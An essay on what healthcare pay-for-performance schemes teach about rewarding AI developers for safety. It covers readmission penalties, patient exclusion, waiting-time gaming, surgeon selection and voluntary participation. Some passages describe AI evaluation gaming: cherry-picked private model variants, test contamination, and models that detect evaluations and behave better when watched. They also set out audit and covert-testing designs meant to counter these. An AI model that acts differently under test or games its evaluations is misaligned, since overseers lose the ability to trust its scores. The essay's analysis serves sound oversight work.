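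Later researchers disagree about whether hospitals with more money at stake improved more. *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* reports larger reductions in readmissions from 2016 to 2019 at hospitals that started with larger penalties, after allowing for regression to the mean. *Association between Medicare’s Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* compares hospitals by their share of Medicare patients and reports no such pattern. That share is a rougher guide to a hospital's penalty, but it is less likely to reflect one bad year.

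### Patients who came back without being readmitted

Medicare counts a readmission only if the hospital bills both stays as inpatient care. A return doesn't count if the patient was "under observation" during either stay, because Medicare treats observation as outpatient care, even though the patient may be in an ordinary ward with the same doctors and nurses as inpatients.

Observation stays became more common during the program, but several researchers looked for evidence that hospitals were using them to hide readmissions and found none. Zuckerman and colleagues found that hospitals with larger increases in observation stays did not have larger reductions in readmissions. *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays* (Wright, Parrish and colleagues, 2023) compared penalized conditions with others. Observation stays grew from 2.2 to 4.0 percent of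 hospitalizations for the penalized conditions and from 4.2 to 5.8 percent for the rest, according to *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective* (Sheehy, Locke and colleagues, 2023). The similar growth suggests that other Medicare rules were responsible, such as audits that denied payment for short inpatient stays.

Leaving out observation stays still distorted the results. *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* (Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues, 2022) calculated readmission rates for 8.9 million hospitalizations in two ways. Under Medicare's definition, the rate for penalized conditions fell by 1.48 percentage points, 0.35 points more than for other conditions. When observation stays were counted both as first stays and as returns, it fell by 0.66 points, slightly less than for other conditions. The study had already limited each claim to nine diagnoses,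 so this reduction in the measured improvement is in addition to the one that Ody and colleagues found.

So the measure went wrong without anyone having to cheat. Being classed as under observation still harmed patients, because Medicare pays for a stay in a nursing facility only after three nights as an inpatient, and nights under observation don't count.

Data from emergency departments are better evidence that hospitals changed their behavior to suit the measure. A patient who returns to the emergency department and goes home again does not count as a readmission. *Assessment of Hospital Readmissions From the Emergency Department* (Hsuan, Carr and colleagues, 2020) used data on 9.9 million patients and found that the program was associated with a 1.4 percent decrease in readmissions among patients who came back to the emergency department. The decrease was 1.2 percent for symptoms that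 usually call for admission, so hospitals were not just turning away people who didn't need a bed. Sheehy and colleagues also cite a 2019 study in which total returns to hospital rose for the penalized conditions once emergency visits and observation stays were counted. Medicare's measure still excludes both (Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues, 2025, *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*).

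*Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (Gupta, 2021) estimates how much of the fall in readmissions came from better care. Regression to the mean would have distorted a comparison of penalized and unpenalized hospitals, so Gupta used data from 2006 and 2007, before the law, to predict how likely each hospital was to face a penalty. Hospitals with a higher predicted risk had more reason to act, and a lucky or unlucky year around 2010 could not affect the prediction. Gupta attributes two-thirds of the observed fall to hospitals' responses to the penalty, and estimates that about half of that response, or roughly a third of the total fall, was better care. The rest of the response was selective admission of patients who came back.

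Ody and Cutler concluded in 2019 that the program probably had a small, favorable effect, preventing between one readmission per 300 admissions and one per 100. The lower figure is implied by Joshi's work, and the higher one comes from an early version of Gupta's. Sabbatini's later result makes the lower figure, or no effect, look more likely. Gupta's estimate rests on a better comparison between hospitals, but it uses Medicare's definition of a readmission.

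### The dispute over deaths

If hospitals turned away patients who needed admission, some of those patients may have died. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018) raised this possibility with data from 8.3 million hospitalizations. After the program began, more patients died within 30 days of leaving the hospital following heart failure or pneumonia, though not following a heart attack. *Is the hospital readmissions reduction program bad for patients?* (Healthcare Economist, 2018) reports that the increase was mainly among patients who had not been readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were refusing people they should have admitted. The researchers did not claim to have proved a causal link, but The Hospitalist quotes them as calling it the "most concerning" possibility.

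Figures from the American College of Cardiology look alarming too. Between 2008 and 2014, heart failure readmissions fell from 23.5 to 21.4 percent, while deaths within 30 days of discharge rose from 7.9 to 9.2 percent.

Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, examined when the trends changed. Readmissions began falling sharply in 2010. Deaths after heart failure had been rising since 2007, three years before the law, and the rise did not clearly speed up when Congress announced the program or when Medicare began collecting penalties.

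That is good evidence against a large effect, but not against a small one. The monthly increase in heart failure deaths after discharge rose from 0.004 percentage points before the law to 0.010 after. Khera and colleagues' margin of error for the change runs from −0.002 to 0.015. The central figure of 0.006 would add up to 0.18 points over 30 months, or about one extra death for every 550 patients, and the top of the range would add up to 0.45 points.

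Death rates can also mislead when they leave out deaths in the hospital. From 2006 to 2014, deaths of pneumonia patients in the hospital fell from 5.3 to 4.0 percent, while deaths in the month after discharge rose from 7.6 to 8.6 percent. The combined rate stayed at about 13.2 percent. A researcher who counted only deaths after discharge would see pneumonia becoming deadlier, though about the same share of patients died. Gupta raises this objection to the study by Wadhera and colleagues in a note for Penn LDI, and points out that they found no meaningful change for heart failure or pneumonia when they counted all deaths within 45 days of admission.

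MedPAC, which examined the question for Congress, concluded that the program had reduced readmissions without increasing deaths. It argues that the average hospital patient had become sicker because doctors were treating more mild cases outside the hospital. Between 2010 and 2017, admissions per Medicare member fell by 9.1 percent for heart failure and 21.9 percent for pneumonia. After adjustment for patients' illnesses, death rates fell for every condition MedPAC studied. But MedPAC admits that it can't cleanly separate real improvement from fuller coding of patients' illnesses, and the adjusted death rates depend on the same claims data as the adjusted readmission rates.

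MedPAC also explained why death rates for both pneumonia and chronic lung disease seemed to rise in 2017. New coding instructions had moved many patients who had both conditions from the pneumonia group to the lung disease group. These patients were probably less likely to die than the average pneumonia patient but more likely than the average lung disease patient, so moving them would raise the death rate in both groups. The death rate for the two groups combined fell slightly, from 14.0 to 13.9 percent.

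The evidence on heart attacks is the most reassuring. Gupta estimates that the penalties reduced heart attack patients' mortality by about 0.45 percentage points within 30 days and 1.3 points within a year, although the first figure is only weakly significant. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* also reports no increase in mortality above the earlier trend, and a decrease among Black patients. On balance, the penalties probably did not cause many deaths, although a small harm to heart failure patients remains possible. A funder that wants to detect such harms has to decide which deaths to count before it sees the results.

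### Excluded patients and unpublished tests

Deliberate manipulation accounted for unusually little of the apparent improvement in the readmission program. Providers in other schemes had more control over the score. Li and Evans distinguish manipulating data from manipulating behavior, such as stopping the clock on a patient's wait.

The UK's Quality and Outcomes Framework let family doctors exclude patients from an indicator, for example because they refused a treatment or could not tolerate it. The rule protects patients from pressure and doctors from losing money over cases they can't help. It also makes scores easy to raise. If 80 of a practice's 100 diabetic patients meet a target, the score is 80 percent. If the practice excludes 10 of the other 20, the score rises to 80/90, or 89 percent.

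*Exclusion of Patients from Pay-for-Performance Targets by English Physicians* (Doran, Fullwood and colleagues, 2008) found less gaming through exclusions than critics feared. The median practice excluded 5.3 percent of patients. Doctors excluded more patients from targets for treatments and results than from targets for routine checks, which makes medical sense because far more people have a reason to avoid a drug than a blood pressure check. The researchers estimated that exclusions accounted for about 1.5 percent of the scheme's cost.

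Money influenced some decisions to exclude patients. A practice earned nothing extra on an indicator once its score passed a maximum, so practices above that point had no financial reason to exclude anyone. Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2010), in *Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract*, used this cutoff to look for gaming in Scotland and found that practices below the maximum excluded more patients.

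AI developers can exclude whole test results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happened on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous replies. The site let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish results only for the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

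Choosing the best of many results inflates the score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 versions each have a true pass rate of 90 percent on a safety test with 500 items. Each score will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 27 will score about 92.7 percent on average, while a developer that submitted one version would average 90 percent. Chatbot Arena's operators disputed the study, arguing in part that the advantage fades as visitors vote on the released model. A one-time test for a prize or certificate would have no later votes to correct the score.

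### Waiting in the ambulance

In the early 2000s the English government told hospitals to admit, transfer or discharge emergency patients within four hours. It published hospitals' ratings, and managers could lose their jobs over poor ones. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the clock started only when the patient came in. When the government measured waits during a week announced in advance, hospitals brought in extra staff and canceled operations for that week. Patient surveys also showed a smaller share leaving within four hours than the hospitals reported.

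The target still did some good. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found that doctors admitted more patients to meet the time limit, which raised costs, but deaths among the affected patients fell by 14 percent. They think shorter waits were the main reason. Evidence of gaming therefore doesn't show that a scheme has failed, so a funder still has to measure the result it cares about.

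A safety test also starts and stops measuring at set points. If it scores only a model's first reply, a developer can train the model to refuse at first and lose no points if it gives in two messages later. Testers can fix this by scoring whole conversations and varying their length, so that developers can't train for one cutoff.

Knowing the test questions beforehand is like knowing which week will be measured. Developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text, which may include, even by accident, published tests and their answers. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote new questions as similar as possible to those in a popular mathematics test. Several families of models scored lower on the new questions, by up to 8 percentage points. Most of the leading models did about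 equally well on both, so the researchers did not find that earlier exposure to the test explained those models' high scores.

### Reports that nobody checks

Medicare gives nursing homes star ratings to help families choose. Some of the measures come from the homes' own reports, including how many residents suffer a fall with a major injury. Residents with such injuries usually go to a hospital, which bills Medicare. Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020), in *Assessment of Nursing Home Reporting of Major Injury Falls*, compared the homes' reports with the hospital claims and found that the homes had reported only 57.5 percent of the 150,828 serious falls in the claims. Some of the gap may be careless paperwork, but leaving out a fall helps a home's rating whether or not the omission is deliberate.

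Better records can also raise a score honestly. In the Veterans Affairs trial of blood pressure bonuses, one doctor told Hysong and colleagues that rechecked readings used to go into written notes, where the scoring system missed them. The doctor had since learned "how to play the game". The patients' care was the same but the score became more accurate, so an evaluator would be wrong to count the change as either improvement or fraud.

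Developers run many safety tests on their own models and publish the results. They choose the wording of the prompts, the settings and the number of attempts, and decide which incidents to report. Most of these figures can't be checked against a separate record, the way a hospital's reported results can be checked against its bills.

### Behavior that changes under inspection

*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examines whether patient death rates differ when hospitals are being inspected. Inspectors from the main US accreditation body arrive without warning and stay for several days, and everyone knows they are there. The study compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Of the patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03 percent died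 within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent of those admitted in the other weeks. At major teaching hospitals, the rates were 5.93 and 6.41 percent.

These patients really did better, so an inspector would have been right to record good care that week. But it would be a mistake to assume that care was as good for the rest of the year.

The counterpart in AI is a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Developers have reported signs that some recent models can detect when they are being evaluated. This could distort safety scores more than inspections distort hospitals' results. Hospital staff can't keep up extra care for long, because it takes time and they get tired. A model that can distinguish tests from real use could behave well in every test with no extra effort, and its developer might not know that it behaves differently in real use.

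### Checks that exposed the problem

Researchers uncovered most of these problems by using information that the provider did not control. Hospital bills exposed the unreported falls, and patient surveys cast doubt on the waiting times. For AI, a funder could ask for complete logs of test runs and have outside experts compare a random sample with the published results. To stop developers from hiding bad results, it could require them to register every version before testing it, and treat any missing result as a fail. Developers could still run their own copy of a public test in secret, so the rule only works if the test that determines payment uses questions they have never seen.

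Testers can also use new questions to detect contamination. Suppose a model passes 95 percent of 500 old items and 90 percent of 500 new ones. The standard error of the difference is 1.7 points, so a 5-point gap is unlikely to be luck, though a 2-point gap could easily be. The new items might also be harder, which testers can check by giving both sets to a model whose training ended before the old items were published. If that model also does 5 points worse on the new set, there is no evidence of contamination.

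Unannounced inspection is easier in AI than in hospitals. Testers can open ordinary customer accounts and send requests that look like everyone else's, which also ensures that they test the model customers use. They could adapt these requests from real conversations, with personal details removed, to reduce the chance that a model detects the test, though nobody can be sure that it hasn't. Developers could identify the testers' accounts by their payment details or unusual pattern of requests, so testers need many accounts and the legal right to use them. Customer accounts don't give testers access to models that a company uses only internally.

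A third check is to look at outcomes that earn no money. Deaths, emergency visits and observation stays served this purpose in the readmission debate. If a scheme pays for refusing requests about biological weapons in English, testers could try the same requests in other languages, or requests about chemical weapons. A large gain on the paid test and none on the unpaid ones suggests that the developer trained for the test. The improvement could also be real but narrow, so the result calls for a closer look rather than an automatic penalty.

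Funders can copy Joshi's pretend program before they pay anyone. They would choose a date before the reward existed, pick the developers with the worst scores at that time, and measure how much those developers improved afterward. This would give a first estimate of how much improvement a reward would seem to cause even if it did nothing, though the estimate will be rough because there are so few developers.

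Failing a check also has to be expensive. Suppose a developer can win $10 million with a false score, and an audit has a 20 percent chance of catching it. If the only punishment is returning the money, cheating earns $8 million on average. To make cheating lose money on average, the fine would have to exceed $40 million on top of repayment. Doubling the chance of detection to 40 percent would cut the necessary fine to $15 million.

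Fines on that scale suit deliberate fraud, such as altered logs. They would be unfair when contamination is accidental or when a model recognizes tests without its developer's knowledge. In those cases the funder can cancel the score, withhold the payment and test again.

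## Deciding who is scored and who may opt in

Even an accurate score can mislead a funder if it covers the wrong patients or the wrong models. A surgeon who accepts only healthier patients will have a lower death rate, and a hospital in a poor area may pay penalties for problems it didn't cause. If joining a scheme is optional, the providers who join may be those who already score well, so the funder pays them without getting any improvement.

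### Surgeons who chose healthier patients

In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing hospital and surgeon rates that November. The states adjusted the rates for patients' illnesses, but a bad rating could still damage a surgeon's reputation.

Eric Peterson and colleagues estimated in 1998 that New York's report cards had cut deaths within 30 days of surgery by 0.7 percentage points. But they studied only patients who had the operation. Surgeons decide whom to operate on, so the drop may partly reflect which patients they chose.

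*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) also followed 1.8 million older Americans who went to the hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little chance to choose these patients. The researchers measured how sick patients were beforehand by average hospital spending on them in the previous year.

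| | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass patients, other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
| Heart attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart attack patients, other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |

The health of heart attack patients changed about as much in the two states as elsewhere, but the patients who received bypass surgery there were healthier than before. After adjusting for other differences, Dranove and colleagues estimated this shift at about 4 to 5 percent.

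Sicker patients did worse as a result. Among heart attack patients who had been hospitalized in the previous year, readmissions for heart failure rose by more than 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 percent, and repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points. Deaths in this group rose in one version of the analysis but not clearly in another. Healthier patients had more bypass operations and slightly fewer readmissions for heart failure.

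The report cards also did some good. Teaching hospitals took on more of the sickest patients, which makes sense if those patients gain most from a skilled hospital. The data cover at most the first four years, so we can't tell from them whether weak surgeons later improved or stopped performing the operation.

Risk adjustment didn't prevent the selection, partly because a surgeon knows more about a patient than the state's records show. Two patients may both be recorded as having diabetes when one is far sicker. Even a formula that is right on average gives a cautious surgeon a reason to refuse risky patients, because outcomes for those patients vary more. For a surgeon who does 50 operations a year, one extra death raises the death rate by 2 percentage points.

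Dranove and colleagues suggest scoring hospitals on everyone who has an illness instead of everyone who gets an operation. A hospital that refuses to operate on a heart attack patient would still be scored on what happens to that patient.

### When providers did not avoid hard cases

In the early 1990s, Maine tied some of its funding for addiction treatment to results, and clinics then seemed to choose clients who were easier to treat. *Selection Incentives in a Performance‐Based Contracting System* (Shen 2003) found that the share of the state's outpatient clients with the most severe problems fell by 7 percent after the change, while it rose by 2 percent in a comparison group covered by Medicaid.

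*Risk selection and matching in performance-based contracting* (Lu, Ma and Yuan, 2003) interprets the Maine scheme more favorably. It found that clinics referred clients elsewhere more often, that treatment matched the severity of clients' problems better, and that any increase in "dumping" was too small to distinguish from chance. The two interpretations could both be right, because an outpatient clinic that sends a severe case to a residential program lowers its own share of severe cases and may well help the client. An evaluator has to find out where clients went to tell referrals from refusals.

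Clinics did not avoid difficult clients under a later Maine contract. In *Incentives in a public addiction treatment system*, Stewart, Reif and colleagues (2018) studied 38,932 clients and found that severity rose about equally in programs with and without the incentive. But the contract failed to shorten waiting times as intended, so, like Premier's small bonuses, it is weak evidence about the effects of stronger incentives.

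Two other schemes also had reassuring results, with some reservations. *Association of Alternative Payment and Delivery Models With Outcomes for Mental Health*, a review, reports no sign of selection under a Delaware contract for detoxification, though that contract was with the state's only provider. *A pain relieving reimbursement program?* reports that the share of surgical patients with other illnesses rose after the Stockholm region began paying partly for results. Surgical patients also had higher incomes than before, so checking only for illness would have missed a possible change in access to care. Of the reviews that Wagenschieber and Blunck collected, some report selection and others find no evidence of it.

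### Which models and uses count

An AI developer can choose what to submit more easily than a surgeon can choose patients. It may sell several models, each in dozens of languages, with or without access to tools such as a web browser or a customer's files. Suppose its use and its pass rates on a safety test look like this:

| Use | Share of use | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| English chat, no tools | 60% | 98% |
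| Chat in other languages | 25% | 92% |
| Any language, with tools | 15% | 80% |

If the developer submits only English chat, it scores 98 percent. Its score across all its products, weighted by use, is 93.8 percent. That is a failure rate of 6.2 percent, about three times the 2 percent implied by the submitted score. Registering every version before testing doesn't solve this if the developer can choose which products to enter.

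The equivalent of scoring everyone with an illness is to score everything that customers can use. The developer would list all its models and settings, and the funder would draw the test sample from that list in proportion to use. The overall score could still hide a rarely used but very dangerous setting, so the riskiest settings need their own minimum scores.

Developers can also choose their users. If a reward depends on how often customers come to harm, a developer could lower that rate by closing the accounts of people who mention suicide. Some of those people might then turn to a less safe product. The funder could detect this by surveying the public rather than the developer's remaining customers.

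### Penalties for treating poor patients

A scheme can be unfair even when providers don't select their patients. Poor patients may return to the hospital more often because they can't afford medicine or have nobody at home to help them. Safety-net hospitals, which treat many such patients, improved about as much as other hospitals under Medicare's readmission penalties, according to *Readmissions performance and penalty experience of safety-net hospitals*. Medicare still penalized a larger share of them than of other hospitals in every year from 2013 to 2016. *Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States*, a review of three Medicare programs, reports that most studies found the programs tended to worsen disparities in healthcare, while a few found little or no such effect.

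The gap in penalties between safety-net and other hospitals disappeared in fiscal 2019, when Medicare first compared hospitals only with peers whose patients were similarly poor. *The Association Between Structural, Performance, and Community Factors* estimates that, after adjusting for size, ownership and other factors, safety-net hospitals were 8.8 percentage points more likely than others to be penalized in fiscal 2018. In 2019 they were only 0.7 points more likely, a gap that could be due to chance. But there was also no clear gap in fiscal 2015 or 2016, before the new rule, so one year without a clear gap doesn't prove that the rule worked.

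The case for adjusting for patients' poverty is that hospitals can't control it, and that a penalty takes money from hospitals that may need it most. The case against is that adjustment sets a lower standard for hospitals that treat the poor, and that comparing those hospitals only with one another hides any worse care they provide.

Both arguments can be right. Suppose 22 percent of patients return at a hospital where every patient is poor, and 18 percent return at one where none are. At hospitals that treat both groups, poor patients return 3 percentage points more often than other patients on the same wards. So poverty seems to explain 3 of the 4 points, and worse care may explain the last one. A formula based on differences within hospitals would adjust for 3 points, while comparing the first hospital only with others like it could adjust for all 4. Bad care may also explain part of the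 3 points, if staff treat poor patients worse than others on the same ward.

Adjustment also doesn't give patients what they lack. *Changes to Racial Disparities in Readmission Rates* argues that adjustment may help but is probably not enough, because earlier studies suggest it may not raise payments to safety-net hospitals. A government could publish unadjusted results so that poor care stays visible, adjust only the penalties, and pay separately to help patients after they go home.

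### Small developers and open-weight models

Small AI developers might ask for similar treatment. If a full set of safety tests costs $2 million, that is 4 percent of annual sales for a company with sales of $50 million, but less than 0.01 percent for one with sales of $36.5 billion. A scheme that ignores this difference could push small companies out or lead them to stay unscored.

This is a reason to subsidize the testing, but not to lower the pass mark. A hospital doesn't cause its patients' poverty, but a developer decides which models to release, and a dangerous model does the same harm whoever made it. Which tests are required can still depend on what a model can do. If a small company's model can't give useful help with biological weapons, the company shouldn't have to pay for an elaborate test of whether the model refuses to give it.

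Open-weight models are harder to compare. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can run the model, retrain it to remove its refusals, and use it without the developer's monitoring. The developer can't withdraw the published weights if a flaw appears. A test of the model as released wouldn't measure these risks. But if the funder tests only the altered version, an open-weight developer gets no credit for safeguards that protect ordinary users.

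The funder could score both versions, and test closed models against the attacks that their customers can attempt. Open-weight models would probably do worse on misuse. It would be wrong to adjust for this by comparing them only with one another, because the extra risk comes from the developer's decision to publish. Such peer groups would also hardly work with so few frontier developers. The benefits of publishing, such as letting outside researchers study a model, may justify separate support, but they don't make the model harder to misuse.

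### Hospitals that could leave

A Medicare experiment with hip and knee replacements gives the best evidence on who joins a voluntary scheme. Medicare normally pays separately for the hospital stay, the surgeon and any later care. In the experiment, it set one price for the operation and the next 90 days of care. A hospital whose patients cost less than that price could keep the difference, and one whose patients cost more might have to pay Medicare back. The experiment rewarded lower spending rather than higher quality, but hospitals faced the same choice about whether to join as they would in a voluntary pay-for-performance scheme.

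From April 2016, Medicare required hospitals in 67 randomly chosen areas to take part, and compared these areas with 104 others. In *Voluntary Regulation*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2021) found that average bills fell by about $790, or 3 percent, mainly because hospitals sent fewer patients to nursing facilities. They found no clear change in complications, emergency visits or readmissions. Medicare saved nothing on average, because its payments to hospitals under the scheme offset the lower bills.

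In January 2018 Medicare made the scheme optional in 33 of the 67 areas, and only 73 of 279 hospitals stayed. Because all 279 had already taken part for almost two years, the researchers could see how the hospitals that left had responded to it, which is normally impossible in a voluntary scheme.

| Average per operation | Hospitals that stayed | Hospitals that left |
|---|---|---|
| Bill before the experiment | $26,146 | $27,776 |
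| Change in bill while participation was required | −$791 | −$665 |
| Change in the nursing-facility part of the bill | −$518 | −$176 |

The hospitals that stayed did so mostly because the price was already favorable to them. They had been $1,630 cheaper to begin with than those that left. They had also cut their bills by $126 more, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The difference in nursing-facility bills is more convincing, and it suggests that hospitals able to change their care were somewhat more likely to stay.

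Suppose the price is $25,000 per operation. One hospital's patients usually cost $23,000, and it can't reduce that. It joins and collects $2,000 per operation without changing anything. Another hospital's patients cost $28,000, and it could save $1,500 on each by changing their care. It would still lose $1,500 per operation, so it stays out and doesn't make those savings.

Using a model of hospitals' decisions, Einav and colleagues estimate that the optional version cost Medicare $1,396 more per operation than a compulsory one would have. Hospitals' choices implied large costs that the billing data don't show. If those costs were real, such as the cost of hiring staff to coordinate care, it was sensible to let hospitals avoid them by leaving. But if managers preferred the old system out of habit, the compulsory version would have been better for society.

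Other research is more favorable to voluntary schemes. *Inducing Participation and Performance Using Financial Incentives* examined another optional Medicare reform and found that hospitals that joined because they expected to gain financially saved more than the average participant, though their quality of care got somewhat worse. *Physician and Hospital Performance in Medicare’s Updated Bundled-Payment Model for Joint Replacement* cites evidence from two earlier schemes that results were similar whether participation was voluntary or compulsory. This is compatible with Einav and colleagues' finding that the hospitals that stayed and those that left had cut their bills by similar amounts. Einav and colleagues are mainly concerned with which hospitals Medicare pays, and how much.

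The hospitals that stayed also had higher quality scores than those that left. Voluntary AI certification would probably also attract developers that are already safer. Certified developers could then look safer than uncertified ones even if certification had changed nothing.

### The cost of changing one developer

Suppose there are five frontier developers and a government wants them all to pass a safety certification. A, B and C already meet the standard. D would have to spend $15 million to meet it and E $55 million. The example ignores the cost of the tests and any extra sales that a certificate brings.

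| Scheme | Who passes | Government pays | Cost per developer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million for each developer that passes | A, B, C, D | $80 million | $80 million |
| $60 million for each developer that passes | All five | $300 million | $150 million |
| $60 million for each developer that failed before | All five | $120 million | $60 million |
| Certification required, no reward | All five | Nothing | Nothing |

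Under the $20 million reward, the government spends $80 million to prompt $15 million of safety work. Raising the reward to $60 million brings in E but costs another $220 million, most of which goes to companies that would have passed anyway. E may be the developer whose models most need the work. Custers and colleagues warn of the same problem in healthcare, where bonus schemes sometimes pay most of their money to providers who had already met the target.

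Payments to A, B and C aren't necessarily wasted. When the UK stopped paying family doctors for certain tasks, recorded performance fell, and a developer under commercial pressure might also lower its standards without a reward. If each of the three had a 20 percent chance of falling below the standard without the reward, the $20 million scheme would prevent an average of 0.6 failures as well as changing D's behavior. It would then cost $80 million divided by 1.6, or $50 million, for each developer whose behavior it changed.

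Paying only developers that failed before looks much cheaper, but it rewards them for having neglected safety. A company that expects the scheme next year could earn $60 million by failing this year's test. The government can prevent this by using results from before it announced the scheme, but this works only once. If it keeps resetting the standard to each company's latest performance, every improvement makes the next reward harder to earn. Einav and colleagues raise similar concerns about tying each hospital's price to its own past costs.

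A less divisive way to save money is to pay only for work that most developers aren't doing. Einav and colleagues simulated a price that left out the hospital stay, because its cost differed greatly between hospitals but hardly changed under the scheme. With a uniform price for everything else, the scheme did about as well as it had with Medicare's prices for individual hospitals. Similarly, an AI funder could stop paying for tests that nearly every developer passes and pay for something rarer, such as letting outsiders test models that a company uses only internally.

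If developers can enroll after finishing a model, they can run a public test on it and join only if it passes. A funder could instead require them to enroll for three years and submit every model they release in that time. Developers would then know less about their future scores when deciding whether to join. Fewer would join, but those that did would have a reason to keep working on safety.

### Whether to make participation compulsory

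Compulsory certification looks best in the table because the table leaves out political opposition and administrative costs. Medicare's experiment met political opposition within months. In September 2016 Tom Price, then a member of Congress, organized a letter signed by 179 members that called compulsory participation unethical and unauthorized. He later became secretary of the department that oversees Medicare and led the effort to roll back such schemes. Medicare canceled two other compulsory schemes before they started and made the joint-replacement scheme optional in half its areas. In other voluntary Medicare payment schemes, between about 15 percent and a third of those eligible have taken part.

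A compulsory AI scheme would also need a legal definition of who must take part, a way to appeal, and inspectors who can deal with unwilling companies. D and E would have to pay the $70 million themselves, and would probably lobby against it. A developer could respond by delaying a product in that country, while a hospital that depends on local patients would find it harder to withhold its services. And if the required test turns out to be a bad measure, every developer covered by the scheme would still have to take it.

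A compromise is to require testing but leave the reward optional. Every frontier developer would take the same tests and publish the results, then decide whether to seek the reward. At $2 million per developer, testing all five would cost $10 million. Before setting a price, the government would learn that three developers already passed. Customers would see E's result even if E never applied.

This would still require a law, though a less demanding one. Without such a law, government agencies could refuse to buy models that haven't taken the tests. That would put pressure only on developers that want to sell to the government, so it would work best if E is one of them.

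## Prizes for the best performers

A government can offer a prize to anyone who solves a problem it describes in advance, such as how to stop a certain type of jailbreak. It can also offer a prize to whoever scores highest, such as the developer whose model resists the most jailbreaks this year. Hospital programs have mostly ranked providers, so we can learn a lot from them about prizes for the highest score, but little about prizes for solving a problem.

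### Bonuses for the top fifth

The Premier demonstration paid bonuses by rank, so a hospital could not know while treating patients what score would earn one. The size of a bonus depended heavily on how many patients the hospital treated. In the first year, 123 hospitals received between $900 and $847,000 each, according to CMS's 2007 fact sheet *Premier Hospital Quality Incentive Demonstration*.

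As scores rose, smaller and smaller differences decided the ranking. RTI International's 2011 evaluation for CMS reports that a hospital needed about 98.1 points for a top bonus in bypass surgery in the second year and 99.5 in the fourth. By then, the thresholds for the second and third tenths were only 0.23 points apart. Winners also changed often, with only 28 to 39 percent of the hospitals in the first year's top fifth still there in the fourth year, depending on the clinical area.

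Many of the weakest hospitals disappeared from the rankings. In four of the five areas, between 25 and 35 percent of the hospitals that started in the bottom fifth had no score by the fourth year, compared with 4 to 15 percent of those that started in the top fifth. Some had too few cases or failed a data check, but the evaluators concluded that low scorers were more likely to drop out. A voluntary AI prize could likewise lose the developers it most needs to influence.

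### When more hospitals could win

Medicare changed the rules in the fourth year to encourage weaker hospitals. It kept the bonus for the top fifth and added an attainment award for any hospital that reached the median score from two years earlier. Hospitals that reached that median could also earn an improvement award if they were among the fifth that had improved most and were not already top performers.

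The number of hospitals receiving an award doubled, from 112 to 225. The attainment award was easy to win because scores had risen so much in two years that often more than 90 percent of hospitals in a clinical area passed the old median. The improvement award helped weak hospitals less than its name suggests, because a hospital still had to beat the median, which was 81.9 points in heart failure. A hospital that rose from 62 to 81 would have escaped a penalty but earned nothing, while one that rose from 81 to 82 would have earned the attainment award.

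Ryan, Blustein and Casalino (2012), in *Medicare’s Flagship Test Of Pay-For-Performance Did Not Spur More Rapid Quality Improvement*, found that hospitals already just above the median improved no more than the others, even though the new rules gave them the strongest incentive. The rules did not appear to speed up improvement among low performers either.

Hospitals may have largely ignored the exact rules because little money depended on them. Some evidence suggests that the amount mattered. In *The Effect Of Pay-For-Performance In Hospitals*, Werner, Kolstad and colleagues (2011) matched 260 Premier hospitals with 780 others and found larger improvements where the targeted conditions supplied more of a hospital's Medicare income, which made its possible bonus larger. Improvements were also larger at hospitals with healthy finances or few local competitors. But the Premier hospitals' overall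 lead had disappeared by the fifth year.

The finding about competitors may matter for AI because frontier developers compete fiercely. Werner and colleagues had expected a bonus to add less where hospitals already competed on published quality scores. Similarly, a prize for AI developers might add little if customers already care about the property it rewards. It could add more if it rewards a property customers rarely notice, such as how well a company controls the models it uses internally.

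### Penalizing the worst quarter

Medicare's 1 percent penalty on the worst quarter of hospitals for hospital-acquired conditions, such as infections, also depends on rank.

*Changes in hospital safety following penalties in the US Hospital Acquired Condition Reduction Program* (Sankaran, Sukul and colleagues, 2019) used the cutoff to test whether the penalty led hospitals to improve. Hospitals that just missed the cutoff should be much like those that just met it, except that they lose the money. If the penalty works, they should improve more afterward. This design, called regression discontinuity, largely avoids the problem of regression to the mean, because hospitals on both sides had similarly bad scores.

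The study covered 3,238 hospitals and 15.5 million hospital stays. After a penalty, hospitals had an estimated 0.16 fewer of the targeted conditions per 1,000 stays, a 6 percent reduction relative to the penalized hospitals' average of 2.72. The margin of error runs from 0.53 fewer (a 19 percent reduction) to 0.20 more (a 7 percent increase). Readmissions and deaths did not clearly change.

The comparison measures the effect of receiving a penalty, not the effect of being threatened with one. Hospitals on both sides of the cutoff knew they might lose money the next year, so if the threat made all of them safer, the comparison would not show it.

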